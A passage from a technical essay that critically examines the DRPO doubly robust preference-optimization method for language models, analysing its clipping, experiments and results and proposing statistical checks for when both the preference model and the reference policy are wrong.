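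The lower limit is harder to justify. Yu and colleagues point out that ratios below 1 can't cause very large variance, so raising them mostly adds bias, and in their experiments doing so reduced accuracy on held-out problems. DRPO's lower limit raises the ratio for any response that is less than a twenty-fifth as likely under π as under the reference policy. The limit is small, so it probably matters much less than the upper one.

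Statisticians who evaluate decision policies from past data have made similar compromises more deliberately. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) describes SWITCH, which uses the doubly robust formula for moderate ratios and the direct method alone where a ratio is too large. *Doubly robust off-policy evaluation with shrinkage* (2019) shrinks the ratios by an amount that minimizes an upper bound on the mean squared error. Xu and colleagues chose DRPO's range without such a calculation, so the range may be far from the best balance between bias and noise, particularly for responses much longer or shorter than those in their experiments.

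The paper capped the ratio at higher values when testing double robustness than in training. To estimate the total preference of a fixed policy, it used a cap of 100 if the reference policy was correct and 40 if it was wrong, explaining that a larger cap shows the property better. A cap of 100 leaves a ratio of 40 unchanged, but the training limit of 2.5 reduces it to a sixteenth of its value. Success in this test is therefore weak evidence that the trained policies have the same protection.

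## What do the experiments on language models show?

With real data, a developer can't check an estimate of total preference, because nobody knows the true value. So Xu and colleagues built a test in which they knew both the true preferences and the true reference policy. They also trained models on two real datasets, where they knew neither.

### A test with known answers

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 25,000 IMDb movie reviews and used it as the reference policy. Given the first five words of a review, this model wrote two continuations. A sentiment classifier, a separate model that estimates the probability s that a text is positive, replaced the human judge. They used its log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), as the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula and drew each label at random with the resulting probability. For example, a continuation that the classifier rates 90% likely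 to be positive beats one rated 80% likely about 69% of the time.

They then trained a second policy on these labels with DPO. To find its true total preference, they had both policies continue 25,000 new openings and averaged the classifier's preference probabilities, which gave 0.681.

Xu and colleagues tested how closely the doubly robust estimate matched that figure with right and wrong auxiliary models. They used the classifier itself as the right preference model and random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong one. The right reference policy was the fine-tuned model, and the wrong one was the same model before fine-tuning. They ran all four combinations on GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters, and averaged the results over 500 simulations. The error was close to zero by 1,500 comparisons when both models were right, but hardly fell beyond 800 when both were wrong.

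They repeated the test with a version of Qwen2.5 that has 7 billion parameters. The mean squared errors were:

| Auxiliary models | 500 comparisons | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.0022 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.0249 | 0.0188 | 0.0168 | 0.0166 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.0669 | 0.0214 | 0.0134 | 0.0084 |
| Both wrong | 0.2652 | 0.0693 | 0.0433 | 0.0460 |

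The typical error, the square root of the last column, is 0.02 when both models are right, 0.13 when only the preference model is wrong, 0.09 when only the reference policy is wrong and 0.21 when both are wrong. Having one correct model clearly helps, which is what Xu and colleagues set out to show.

The second row, however, where only the preference model is wrong, doesn't fit the guarantee. Because the reference policy is correct, the error should go to zero as the data grow. Instead, when the number of comparisons rises sixfold, the error falls by a third and then levels off near 0.0166. The same increase cuts the error by a factor of 5.7 when both models are right and by a factor of 8 when the reference policy is wrong.

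Clipping is the most likely reason, because this test's cap of 100 leaves part of the preference model's error uncorrected. Random numbers average ½, so the direct method would have estimated a total preference of about 0.5, which is 0.18 too low. If the remaining miss of 0.13 is nearly all bias, the correction removed only about 30% of that error. A cap of 100 would have this effect if a typical response from the DPO-trained policy had a true ratio of about 330. The sampling settings could also be responsible, since the fine-tuned model's probabilities are correct only if they match how the responses were drawn. Either way, the result shows that a correct reference policy isn't enough for an accurate estimate when the software departs from the theorem's formula.

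### The comparison that is missing

Kang and Schafer compared doubly robust estimators with regression and weighting, using the same two wrong models throughout. Xu and colleagues don't report results for the direct method or importance sampling separately, so their table shows that two wrong models are worse than one, but not whether a developer with two wrong models should have used a simpler method.

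Part of the missing comparison, the direct method's error, can be calculated. When the preference model outputs random numbers, the direct method estimates about ½ regardless of the data. This is about 0.18 from the true value, so the squared error is about 0.033 at every sample size. With both models wrong, the doubly robust estimator did worse than a constant estimate of ½, with a squared error of 0.265 for 500 comparisons and 0.046 for 3,000.

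This calculation assumes a true value of 0.681, the only one Xu and colleagues give, for both the smaller and larger models. If the larger model's true value were above about 0.71, the doubly robust estimator would have a lower squared error than a guess of ½ at 3,000 comparisons. At 500 comparisons the assumption makes no difference, because the estimator's squared error is above 0.25, the most that a guess of ½ can have.

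The direct method would also have done better than the doubly robust estimator when the preference model was exactly right, because the correction then adds only noise. Each record would contribute a number between 0 and 1 with the correct average, so with 3,000 comparisons the direct method's mean squared error could not exceed 0.25/3,000, or about 0.00008. The doubly robust estimator's mean squared error was 0.0004 with both models right and 0.0084 with only the preference model right.

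These experiments provide little evidence about models that are only *slightly* wrong. The wrong preference model outputs random numbers, which would have a typical error of 0.29 even if every true preference were exactly ½, and the error grows as true preferences move toward 0 or 1. No developer would deploy a preference model like that. The wrong reference policy is also crude, because a general language model is unlikely to continue a five-word prompt as a movie review. Any estimator would struggle with so little information in either model, so both admirers and critics of double robustness would have predicted a poor result.

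Random numbers also can't reproduce the shared mistakes that come from two models having the same base model or training text. The policy under evaluation was fixed in advance, not chosen for its high doubly robust estimate, so the test leaves out training's tendency to select overestimated policies.

Xu and colleagues also interpret the low error when both models are correct as support for semiparametric efficiency. An error close to zero is consistent with efficiency, but an estimator with twice the smallest possible variance could also produce one. To test efficiency, they would have had to calculate the bound for this problem and compare the measured error with it.

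### Training on summaries and dialogue

The training experiments test whether DRPO produces better language models than its competitors. Xu and colleagues ran two versions of DRPO on each of two datasets. DRPO-BT predicts preferences with a Bradley–Terry reward model, and DRPO-GPM uses a general preference model.

For the TL;DR summaries, Xu and colleagues started from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model that other developers had fine-tuned, and used a matching reward model from the same source. For the HH dialogues, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on both the winning and losing responses and trained their own reward models. Within each task, the preference models shared the same base model and data, so DRPO-GPM had no extra information. Xu and colleagues say hardware limits kept them from training larger models.

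The competitors were PPO, DPO and seven variants of DPO. GPT-4o-mini acted as the judge and saw each pair of responses in random order.

On TL;DR, both versions of DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO, including at two lower sampling temperatures, and DRPO-BT also beat all seven variants. On HH, DRPO-GPM did best, while DRPO-BT beat PPO in 57% of comparisons but was about level with DPO.

Xu and colleagues also tested the HH models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The benchmark normally compares each model with GPT-4-Turbo, but all the small models did badly against it, so Xu and colleagues used the fine-tuned starting model as the opponent instead. The next table combines these results with those for TL;DR. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for length because judges tend to prefer longer answers.

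| Method | DRPO-BT's win rate against it on TL;DR | Its win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 72.5% | 92.2% |
| rDPO | 65.0% | 86.9% |
| DRPO-GPM | – | 86.4% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 85.1% |
| DPO | – | 83.9% |
| RSO | 69.5% | 80.6% |
| IPO | 98.5% | 78.3% |
| ORPO | 57.5% | 75.9% |
| CPO | 90.0% | 73.6% |

The three variants in the top half of the table, Dr. DPO, rDPO and cDPO, are designed for datasets with some flipped labels. Xu and colleagues suggest that DRPO would improve if its preference model also allowed for flipped labels, which is plausible but untested. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 85% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Dr. DPO's lead over DRPO is therefore probably real, but DRPO's lead over ordinary DPO could be chance.

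The TL;DR win rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which is consistent with 200 comparisons for each rate. If there were 200, the 95% confidence interval for DRPO's 57.5% win rate against ORPO runs from about 51% to 64%. The other wins are too large to attribute to chance.

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues report "superior and more robust performance than state-of-the-art algorithms". The TL;DR results support this description, but it somewhat overstates the HH results.

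### Does the correction explain the wins?

Xu and colleagues treat TL;DR as a case of a wrong reference policy because its training data were filtered, and HH as a case of a wrong preference model because its labels are noisy. Both are reasonable guesses, but the researchers didn't measure how wrong the model was in either case. The other model in each experiment was probably wrong too, since the TL;DR reward model is unlikely to be exact and the HH reference policy was a reconstruction. If so, the good results are more encouraging than they would be with only one wrong model, but they can't show which of the two errors DRPO overcame.

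The TL;DR results only partly fit the explanation that a wrong reference policy held back DPO and its variants. ORPO and CPO have no reference policy in their loss, so if that were the only problem, both should have come close to DRPO. ORPO did, but CPO lost 90% of its comparisons. IPO's result is even harder to interpret. It lost 98.5% of its comparisons, although in the limit of unlimited data it maximizes the same total preference as DRPO. A defeat that heavy looks more like the result of an unsuitable setting than of a slightly wrong reference policy. Xu and colleagues ran DPO and most of its variants with a software library's default settings but searched over several settings for PPO, which makes DRPO's win over PPO more convincing than its wins over those methods.

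PPO also gave the clearest example of harm from a bad preference model. Its results on HH depended heavily on how long the reward model had trained. When the reward model was overconfident, the policy collapsed into repeating high-reward tokens, so Xu and colleagues used the reward model from the first pass through the data, which predicted 72.1% of held-out labels correctly. DRPO-BT also used a reward model and still beat PPO, and they count this as evidence of robustness.

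But DRPO and PPO differ in more than the correction. DRPO maximizes a predicted win probability, which can't exceed 1, while PPO maximizes a reward that can keep growing. A bounded objective alone might have prevented some of the collapse. DPO, which trains without new responses, differs from DRPO even more. Training DRPO with and without the correction, and changing nothing else, would isolate the effect of double robustness, but Xu and colleagues report no such comparison.

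DRPO-GPM did noticeably better than DRPO-BT on HH, which suggests that the preference model may have mattered more than expected from the theory. With a correct reference policy, no clipping and enough data, the two should perform equally well, because the correction would remove the errors of either preference model. The narrow clipping range used in training may have left most of the preference model's error in place, although a wrong reference policy or limited data could have the same effect.

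VRPO, which needs a good reference policy, gained more on HH than on TL;DR, while DRPO did better on TL;DR. This contrast fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because the two sets of experiments used different baselines.

The judge is another source of doubt. Its instructions for summaries were to prefer the shorter one as long as it was clear, which helps any method that writes briefly. In one published example, a Reddit user writes that a friend had emailed herself private photos of the user's boyfriend. DRPO-BT's summary wrongly has the boyfriend sending pictures of the friend. The judge still preferred it, on the grounds that it captured the main issue concisely. DPO's summary of the same post was hardly better, so the choice may have been defensible, but the judge's explanation did not mention the error.

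Every DRPO result above comes from the team that designed the method. The team has published its code, so others should find it fairly easy to run the experiment that would answer more of these questions.

### An experiment with graded errors

An experiment on the case where both models are slightly wrong would gradually increase the error in each. The IMDb test is a good place to start because the true preferences and the true reference policy are both available, so an experimenter can add errors of any chosen size.

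For the preference model, the experimenter would add an error to each response's reward before applying the Bradley–Terry formula, which keeps the predictions consistent when the two responses are swapped. For the reference policy, they would add an error to the log-probability of each whole response and rescale so that the probabilities still sum to 1. The two errors could be independent or have a chosen correlation, ρ. If ρ is positive, responses whose reward is too high also tend to have a reference probability that is too high.

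The bias formula predicts roughly what should happen. Suppose the preference model's errors on the new policy's responses average m and have standard deviation d, and the errors in log π̂_ref have standard deviation b. If the errors are normal, and the reference-policy errors are unrelated to which responses the new policy favors, then

doubly robust bias = −m · (exp(b²) − 1) + ρ · d · b · exp(b²).

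The first term is the overcorrection from weights that are too large on average, and the second comes from errors that occur in the same places. The table shows the biases for m = 0.03, d = 0.1 and a true total preference of 0.681. The bias for importance sampling is calculated on the assumption that the reference-policy errors are also unrelated to response quality.

| Error in log π̂_ref, b | Direct method | Importance sampling | Doubly robust, ρ = 0 | Doubly robust, ρ = 0.5 | Doubly robust, ρ = −0.5 |
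|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.030 | 0.007 | −0.000 | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.044 | −0.002 | 0.011 | −0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.193 | −0.009 | 0.024 | −0.041 |
| 1.0 | 0.030 | 1.170 | −0.052 | 0.084 | −0.187 |

With b at 0.1 or 0.25, the doubly robust estimate should be the best of the three whatever the correlation. With b at 1, the direct method should be best in every column. Between these values, the ranking depends on the correlation. At b = 0.5, the doubly robust bias is less than a third of the direct method's if the errors are unrelated, but larger if ρ is −0.5. For a response of 128 tokens, b = 0.5 corresponds to independent errors of about 4% per token. The experiment should therefore concentrate its settings between b values of about 0.25 and 1, where the ranking is likely to change. Xu and colleagues tested only no error and a very large error.

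These predictions cover only bias, and real errors won't be normally distributed, so a second set of runs should use errors that arise naturally. The experimenter could train reward models on 500, 5,000 and 50,000 labels, and build a series of reference policies by mixing the fine-tuned model's token probabilities with the base model's in proportions from 0% to 100%. Since the truth is known, they could measure ρ directly and check whether it grows when both models come from the same base model.

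In each setting, the experimenter should run all three estimators on the same records, with several sample sizes and a few hundred repetitions. They should report the bias and the root mean squared error, and also the median error, because a few extreme samples dominated the root mean squared error in Kang and Schafer's simulation. They should run every setting both without clipping and with the caps of 2.5, 40 and 100 that Xu and colleagues used. Most of this takes little compute, because the language models have to write the responses and compute their probabilities only once, and each repetition is a new draw from the stored records.

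The last part compares the policies that the estimates select. An estimator that is 0.2 too high for every policy still ranks the best one first, but an estimator with smaller errors that vary between policies may not. A simple version would save 50 policies from different stages of training, take the one each estimator rates highest, and compare their true total preferences. A fuller version would train a policy on each of the three estimates, from the same starting point and with the same penalty, and use the classifier to score the results on new openings.

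For the training runs, the artificial errors should depend on a feature a policy can learn, such as the length of a response or whether it mentions an actor. If each response got an unrelated random error, a policy would have trouble finding the overestimated responses, and all three methods would look safer than they are.

The test would also be closer to real preference data if half of the labels came from a second classifier with a different criterion, such as brevity. The sentiment classifier's labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly, so a reward model with enough capacity and data could eventually match them. Mixing in the second classifier's labels would generally break the Bradley–Terry pattern, and the reward model would then stay slightly wrong however many comparisons it was trained on. The experimenter would still know the true total preference.

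## Which checks could reveal that both models are wrong?

Both of Kang and Schafer's wrong models passed the checks that most analysts would run. Kang and Schafer examined a sample of 200 people, in which the outcome regression explained 81% of the variance, and a plot of its residuals against its predictions showed no obvious outliers and little sign of a curve. For the propensity model they ran a link test, which adds the square of the predicted log-odds as a covariate to see whether it helps predict who responds. The squared term didn't help significantly (p = 0.20).

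These checks measure how well each model fits the data overall. In preference optimization, developers usually measure something similar, namely how often the preference model correctly predicts held-out labels and how well π̂_ref predicts held-out text. But the bias of a doubly robust estimate depends on whether both models are wrong about the same responses, and on how often π writes those responses. More useful checks therefore have to test both models on the same responses, especially those π writes often. Such checks can reveal errors, but passing them doesn't prove that a model is right.

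### Comparing the three estimates

Xu and colleagues give formulas for the direct, importance-sampling and doubly robust estimates, and a developer can compute all three from the same records. The doubly robust estimate has the same expected value as the direct estimate if the preference model is correct, and the same expected value as the importance-sampling estimate if the reference policy is correct. So if the doubly robust estimate differs from both by more than chance would explain, both models are wrong.

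For a single record, the differences are

doubly robust − direct = ½ [ŵ(y₁) − ŵ(y₂)] · [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)],

doubly robust − importance sampling = (direct estimate) − ½ [ŵ(y₁) · ĝ(y₁, y₂) + ŵ(y₂) · (1 − ĝ(y₁, y₂))].

To test either difference, the developer averages it over records not used in training and divides the average by its standard error. A result beyond about ±2 would be unusual if the relevant model were correct.

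In the earlier example with answers A and B, when the preference model was wrong and π̂_ref gave A a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the direct estimate was 0.62, importance sampling gave 0.67, and the doubly robust estimate was 0.54. With only 100 comparisons, both differences would typically be nearly three standard errors from zero. The test works well here because the importance ratios are small. When a few ratios are in the thousands, the standard errors can be so large that the test can't distinguish any difference from zero.

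The second formula contains no human labels, because z cancels. It compares the preference model's average prediction for new responses with a reweighted average of its predictions for recorded ones. A developer can therefore test the reference policy on any responses it generated, including ones that nobody has labeled. But the comparison requires the preference model's two predictions for a pair to sum to 1. A judge that favors the first response could produce a difference even when π̂_ref is exactly right.

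An estimate outside the range from 0 to 1 is a cruder warning, since total preference is a probability. Robins and his colleagues point out in their *Comment* that if the outcome in Kang and Schafer's simulation had been yes or no, simple weighting could have estimated its average at above 17 in their worst sample. Correct weights can also produce impossible values by chance, but a developer shouldn't use such an estimate either way.

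Agreement between the estimates is much weaker evidence. Suppose the preference model is 0.2 too high for half of π's responses and 0.1 too low for the rest, so the direct estimate is 0.05 too high. Suppose also that π̂_ref is right about the overrated responses but gives the underrated ones half their true probability. The correction subtracts 0.2 for the overrated responses and adds 0.2 for the underrated ones, so it averages to zero. The doubly robust and direct estimates then agree, but both are 0.05 too high. If the underrated responses really win 60% of the time, importance sampling is 0.30 too high. The developer would correctly conclude that π̂_ref is wrong, but might also conclude that the preference model is fine.

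The estimates can also agree because the mistakes are too mild to matter. *Cross-Fitted Doubly Robust Estimation with Student-t Outcome Engines* (2026) describes a simulation in which the analyst's models omitted the nonlinear terms. Over 500 samples of 650 people, no estimator had a bias above 0.018, and the results couldn't distinguish regression, weighting and the doubly robust estimators by bias. Agreement between the estimates therefore doesn't show that either model is correct.

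*Assumption-lean falsification tests of rate double-robustness of double-machine-learning estimators* (Liu, Mukherjee and Robins, 2023) presents a formal test of rate double robustness, the assumption about the product of the two models' errors that analysts usually cite to justify their confidence intervals. The test doesn't restrict how complicated the true functions can be. If it rejects the assumption, the analyst loses the justification for the interval, although the interval might still be accurate if the errors partly cancel. The analyst learns almost nothing if the test doesn't reject the assumption. Liu and colleagues explain that no such test can catch every violation, even with unlimited data, and that without restrictions on the true functions, no test can establish that the bias itself is negligible.

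### Do the importance ratios average one?

If the preference model in the second formula above always predicts ½, the difference becomes ½ − ¼ [ŵ(y₁) + ŵ(y₂)]. This averages zero only if the importance ratios average one. So with a correct reference policy,

(1/2n) Σ [ŵ(y₁) + ŵ(y₂)] ≈ 1.

When the reference policy is wrong, the gap between this average and 1 estimates the average weight error. The doubly robust bias is the average preference error times the average weight error, plus the covariance of the two errors. The check therefore gives no information about the average preference error or the covariance, and the covariance caused most of the bias in the worst survey example.

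In *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, London and Joachims turn this idea into tests for recommendation systems, with limits on how often the tests raise false alarms or miss a problem. The tests detect when a system didn't randomize enough and when later filtering made the recorded probabilities wrong. Filtering is also a risk in preference data. In an earlier example, a developer discarded half of the A's before labeling, so A made up a third of the responses. If π writes A 80% of the time, the ratios calculated from the original log are 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and their average over the remaining responses is 0.8 instead of 1.

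However, the ratios can average exactly one even when the reference policy is badly wrong. Jeunen and London (2023) prove this in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* for a system that chose items using information the analyst doesn't have. In their example, one item earns an average reward of 0.7 from every user, while a niche item earns 1.0 from a minority and nothing from the rest. Suppose the minority is a quarter of users, and the system shows each user the more suitable item 95% of the time. An analyst who knows only how often the system showed each item would estimate that always showing the niche item earns 0.86, when it would earn 0.25. The analyst would therefore wrongly choose the niche item over the first one.

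The ratios still average one in this example because the analyst estimated the probabilities from the items' frequencies in the log. Jeunen and London note that older tests pass automatically because they compare the estimated probabilities with those same frequencies. A developer who fine-tunes π̂_ref on the dataset's responses faces a similar problem. If the dataset omits earlier turns of a conversation that affected both the original model's responses and people's choices, π̂_ref could match the overall frequencies and still give the wrong ratio for individual records.

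Checking particular features is more demanding. For any numerical feature h of a response, such as its length or whether it is a refusal, the reweighted average over the dataset should match the average over new responses from π:

(1/2n) Σ [ŵ(y₁) · h(y₁) + ŵ(y₂) · h(y₂)] ≈ E_π[h(y)].

If the reweighted responses average 80 tokens and π's new responses average 110, something is wrong with the ratios, or there are too few of them. Ridgeway and McCaffrey used this kind of balance to tune their propensity model, and checking it needs no human labels. But this check would not have caught the problem in Jeunen and London's example, because reweighting by item frequencies reproduces every feature of the items.

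The developer should also check how unequal the ratios are. The effective sample size is

(Σ ŵ)² / Σ ŵ²,

which equals the number of responses when all the ratios are the same and approaches 1 when one ratio dominates. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates it to the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. For bounded quantities, importance sampling is accurate when the number of samples is much larger than 1 plus that divergence, and the effective sample size is roughly the first number divided by the second. It also helps to look at the share of the total weight held by the largest ratio, or the largest ten. If ten responses out of 20,000 hold half the weight, the correction rests mostly on how people judged those ten.

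These measures show whether an estimate is likely to be noisy, but not whether the ratios are right. *Beyond Actor-Partner Associations* (2026), a paper on how treating one member of a pair affects the other, includes a simulation in which nobody's chance of treatment was too close to zero. The doubly robust estimator's bias was below 0.01 when at least one model was correct, and about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. When both models were wrong, the bias was 0.308 and only 51% of the intervals contained the true value. An analyst who looked only for extreme weights might well have missed that bias.

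### How rare responses hide a failure

Suppose 1% of π's responses are of a type that the reference policy writes once in 100,000 responses. The true importance ratio for these responses is 1,000. If π̂_ref underestimates their probability by a factor of 50, the estimated ratio is 50,000. For simplicity, suppose that π̂_ref is right about everything else and that π otherwise behaves like the reference policy.

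A dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses, and there is an 82% chance that none is of the rare kind. If none is, the ratios average 0.99 and the effective sample size is almost 20,000, so both checks look excellent. If one rare response appears, the average rises to about 3.5 and the effective sample size falls to about 2. With a residual of 0.5, that response would move the doubly robust estimate by 1.25. Similarly, most samples in Kang and Schafer's simulation contained no respondent with an enormous weight.

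Even when the reference policy is correct, the difficulty remains if π has moved far from it. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurate importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the KL divergence from the distribution of interest to the one that supplied the samples. If the divergence is 0.1 per token, D is 12.8 over 128 tokens, which requires about 360,000 samples.

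With far fewer samples, the estimate will usually be too low. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the exact result. With n = exp(D − t) samples, the chance that the estimate reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of the true value is at most

exp(−t/2) + P(log ratio ≤ D − t/2) / (1 − δ),

where the probability P is for responses from π. This limit is small when t is large and the log ratios stay close to their average, D. It applies directly to the average importance ratio, whose true value is 1. An average of 0.3 may therefore mean that the dataset is too small, not that π̂_ref is wrong. A developer who can run the reference policy could generate more responses, without labeling them, and see whether the average rises toward 1.

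Calculating a standard error from the same ratios doesn't solve the problem either. If the dataset contains none of the responses with huge ratios, the estimated variance is small too. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that a growing sample will probably pass a check based on this variance before its size exceeds a bound that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however far apart the two distributions are. They suggest instead averaging the largest ratio's share of the total over repeated samples.

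A practical alternative is to generate responses from π and calculate their ratios. In the example above, 1,000 new responses would include about ten of the rare kind, each with an estimated ratio of 50,000, so the average ratio would be about 500. If π̂_ref were correct, this average would equal the average squared ratio over the reference policy's responses, so dividing the number of recorded responses by it predicts the effective sample size. The prediction here is about 40, compared with the 20,000 that the dataset seemed to offer. This check also needs no labels. It can't establish whether the ratio should be 50,000 or 1,000, but it shows where such an error would affect the estimate most.

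Another approach extrapolates from the largest ratios in the data. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) fits a curve to them and estimates a number, k̂, that describes how slowly ratios become rarer as they get larger. When k̂ is above 0.7, the importance sampling estimate and its standard error are unreliable in practice. If the true k is 1 or more, the ratios have no finite average. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives a stricter threshold for small samples, the lower of 0.7 and 1 − 1/log₁₀(S), where S is the number of samples. With 100 samples, the threshold is 0.5.

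The paper that introduced k̂ also recommends calculating it for the ratio multiplied by the quantity of interest, which for DRPO would be the residual. A high k̂ can indicate that there are larger ratios than any yet seen, but only if they continue the pattern of those in the dataset. It would not detect the isolated kind of response in the example.

Developers should run all these checks on the ratios before clipping. After DRPO limits them to 2.5, the effective sample size will look adequate almost regardless of π. The average clipped ratio is still worth recording. If π̂_ref is correct, the lower limit has little effect, and the preference model's error is unrelated to the ratio, this average equals the fraction of that error that the correction removes. An average of 0.2 would mean that the method relies mostly on the preference model.

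### Looking for patterns in the residuals

If the preference model is correct, the residual z − ĝ(y₁, y₂) averages zero for every kind of comparison. So for any function h that the developer chooses in advance,

(1/n) Σ h(x, y₁, y₂) · [z − ĝ(y₁, y₂)] ≈ 0.

Setting h to ½ [ŵ(y₁) − ŵ(y₂)] gives the difference between the doubly robust and direct estimates. Setting h to 1 for one group of comparisons and 0 for the rest tests whether the preference model is right on average in that group. The preference model must not have been trained on the labels used in these checks, or the residuals will look too small.

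A check that averages residuals can easily miss a serious error if it ignores the order of the two responses. Suppose the preference model gives the longer response in every pair a win probability that is 0.1 too high. The residual then averages −0.1 when the longer response comes first and +0.1 when it comes second. If the order is random, these cancel and the overall average is zero. They also cancel within any group defined without regard to order, such as all comparisons about cooking.

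The developer should therefore put the longer response first in each pair, changing z to 1 − z where the responses swap places, and then average. To test for favoritism toward one source model, the developer should instead put that model's response first. The average in the original order is useful only for detecting a judge that favors whichever response it sees first.

A group of 1,000 comparisons gives a standard error of at most 0.016, so an average error of 0.05 would usually show up clearly. With 100 comparisons, the standard error can be as large as 0.05, and the same average error could easily go unnoticed. Testing many groups also creates false alarms. With 20 groups and a 5% threshold, one group will fail on average even if the preference model is perfect.

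Grouping by the importance ratio is particularly useful because it can reveal errors where the correction has the most influence. Kang and Schafer made the equivalent plot for their simulation, with the outcome model's residuals on the vertical axis and the propensity model's log-odds on the horizontal axis. A straight line fitted to these points had to be flat, because the log-odds were a linear combination of covariates already in the regression. But a smooth curve suggested that the predictions were slightly low in the middle and slightly high at both ends.

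That was only a faint sign of trouble. In Tan's version of the simulation, the wrong regression fitted the respondents almost perfectly, but when Kang and Schafer made the same plot, it showed obvious errors at both ends. The errors among people with a low propensity mattered a great deal, while those among people with a high propensity hardly mattered, because few similar people had missing outcomes.

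To make this plot for preference data, the developer would put the response with the larger importance ratio first in each pair, then plot the residual against log ŵ(first) − log ŵ(second). The right-hand side matters most because it contains the responses that π has come to favor. If the curve falls below zero there, the preference model overrates the kind of response that training is moving toward.

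That side may contain very few comparisons. With 50, the standard error is about 0.07, which is larger than many errors that would matter. Plots of existing labels also can't test the preference model on responses that the reference policy never generated.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

The most direct check is to have people compare π with the reference policy on new prompts. Each policy writes one response per prompt, and a person sees the two in random order and chooses one without knowing which policy wrote it. The share of comparisons that π wins is an unbiased estimate of its total preference and doesn't depend on either auxiliary model. If the reference policy is no longer available, a response from the dataset can replace its response, provided that training didn't use that record.

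For a 95% margin of error m, the required number of labels is

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m².

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = ½, so a margin of two percentage points needs at most 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0004, or about 2,400 labels. That is far fewer than the 33,000 prompts for which OpenAI gathered rankings to train InstructGPT. The last column of the table shows how large the bias in the doubly robust estimate must be for this check to detect it 80% of the time, if that estimate has little sampling noise.

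| Fresh labels | Margin of error | Bias detected four times out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 385 | 5 points | 7.1 points |
| 1,068 | 3 points | 4.3 points |
| 2,401 | 2 points | 2.9 points |
| 9,604 | 1 point | 1.4 points |

In the IMDb test by Xu and colleagues, the typical error with two wrong models was 21 points even with 3,000 comparisons. Checking against 385 fresh labels would almost certainly have exposed an error that large. Detecting a one-point error would take far more labels, but an error that small would also do less harm.

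These figures assume independent comparisons, so each should use a different prompt. The new annotators and prompts should also resemble the old ones. If the original labels came from software engineers and the new ones from students, a difference might reflect the two groups' tastes instead of an error in the models. An AI judge would cost less than human annotators, but one built on the same base model as ĝ could share its mistakes and confirm a wrong estimate.

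Fresh labels can also show whether the correction was the right size. On the new pairs, the average of z − ĝ(y, y′), with π's response first, estimates what the correction should have added to the direct estimate. If this average is −0.02 but the correction was −0.15, the preference model only slightly overestimated how often π's responses are preferred, and the correction made the estimate much worse. This comparison needs no importance ratios because the new responses come from π.

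The check covers only one policy, so a good result is weak evidence about other policies that training might have chosen. If the estimate is wrong, the cause may not be two wrong models. Clipping can bias the estimate even when the reference policy is correct, and so can evaluating π on the same records used to train it. The other checks may help find the cause.

### Changing both models

A developer can also try several versions of each model. In their *Comment*, Robins and his colleagues propose fitting many propensity models and many outcome models, then calculating the doubly robust estimate for every combination. The next table shows the value each combination's estimate approaches as the data grow in the example with answers A and B.

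| Estimated chance that the reference policy writes A | ĝ predicts that A beats B 60% of the time | 70% (correct) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

When the reference policy is correct, changing the preference model doesn't change the estimate, so all the estimates in that row agree. Likewise, all the estimates in the column for the correct preference model agree. A developer who had tried only wrong models would see only the other four estimates, which range from 0.43 to 0.62 and differ within every row and column. That would be good evidence that none of the candidate models was correct.

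Robins and his colleagues turn this into a formal test. If the estimates in a row differ by more than chance would explain, the analyst can reject that row's propensity model. The same test applies to a column and its outcome model. This is more relevant than an ordinary test of fit because it detects only errors that affect the final estimate. They warn against relying on the row and column whose estimates agree most closely, because a wrong model may pass if its test has little power, which is especially likely when the weights vary greatly. They still consider the table a useful informal measure of how much the estimate depends on the choice of models.

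The candidates also have to differ enough that they don't all make the same errors. Five preference models trained from the same base model on the same labels may all overrate the same responses. Their estimates would then agree, and the developer would reject nothing despite the shared error. A better set would include models trained from different base models, an outside judge, and both Bradley–Terry and general preference models. For the reference policy, the developer could fine-tune different base models on different parts of the data.

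The *Comment* also mentions a proposal to use simulated data. In preference optimization, the developer would temporarily treat ĝ and π̂_ref as the truth, generate responses from π̂_ref and labels from ĝ, and run the estimator on them. Both models are correct in this simulation, so the developer can calculate the true total preference by the direct method. If the doubly robust estimate is still far from that value, the cause must be clipping, extreme ratios or a software error. This test can rule out some other explanations for a bad estimate, but it can't reveal that the models are wrong about real people.

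For training, the most important check is whether a small change to a model changes the chosen policy. In the earlier example with three possible responses, B's estimate of 0.62 exceeded A's 0.60 because π̂_ref assigned B a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05. Raising that probability to 0.02 lowers B's estimate to about 0.55, so A is chosen instead. A developer who saw the choice flip after such a small change would have good reason to distrust it, even without knowing the true probability.

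Retraining a language model for every pair of auxiliary models would take a lot of compute. An evaluator can instead save policies from several stages of training and rank them under each pair. If the same policy always ranks first, the choice is at least stable across those models. If different policies rank first, collecting new comparisons between the leading candidates is probably the best way to decide.

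### Repeating the checks as the policy changes

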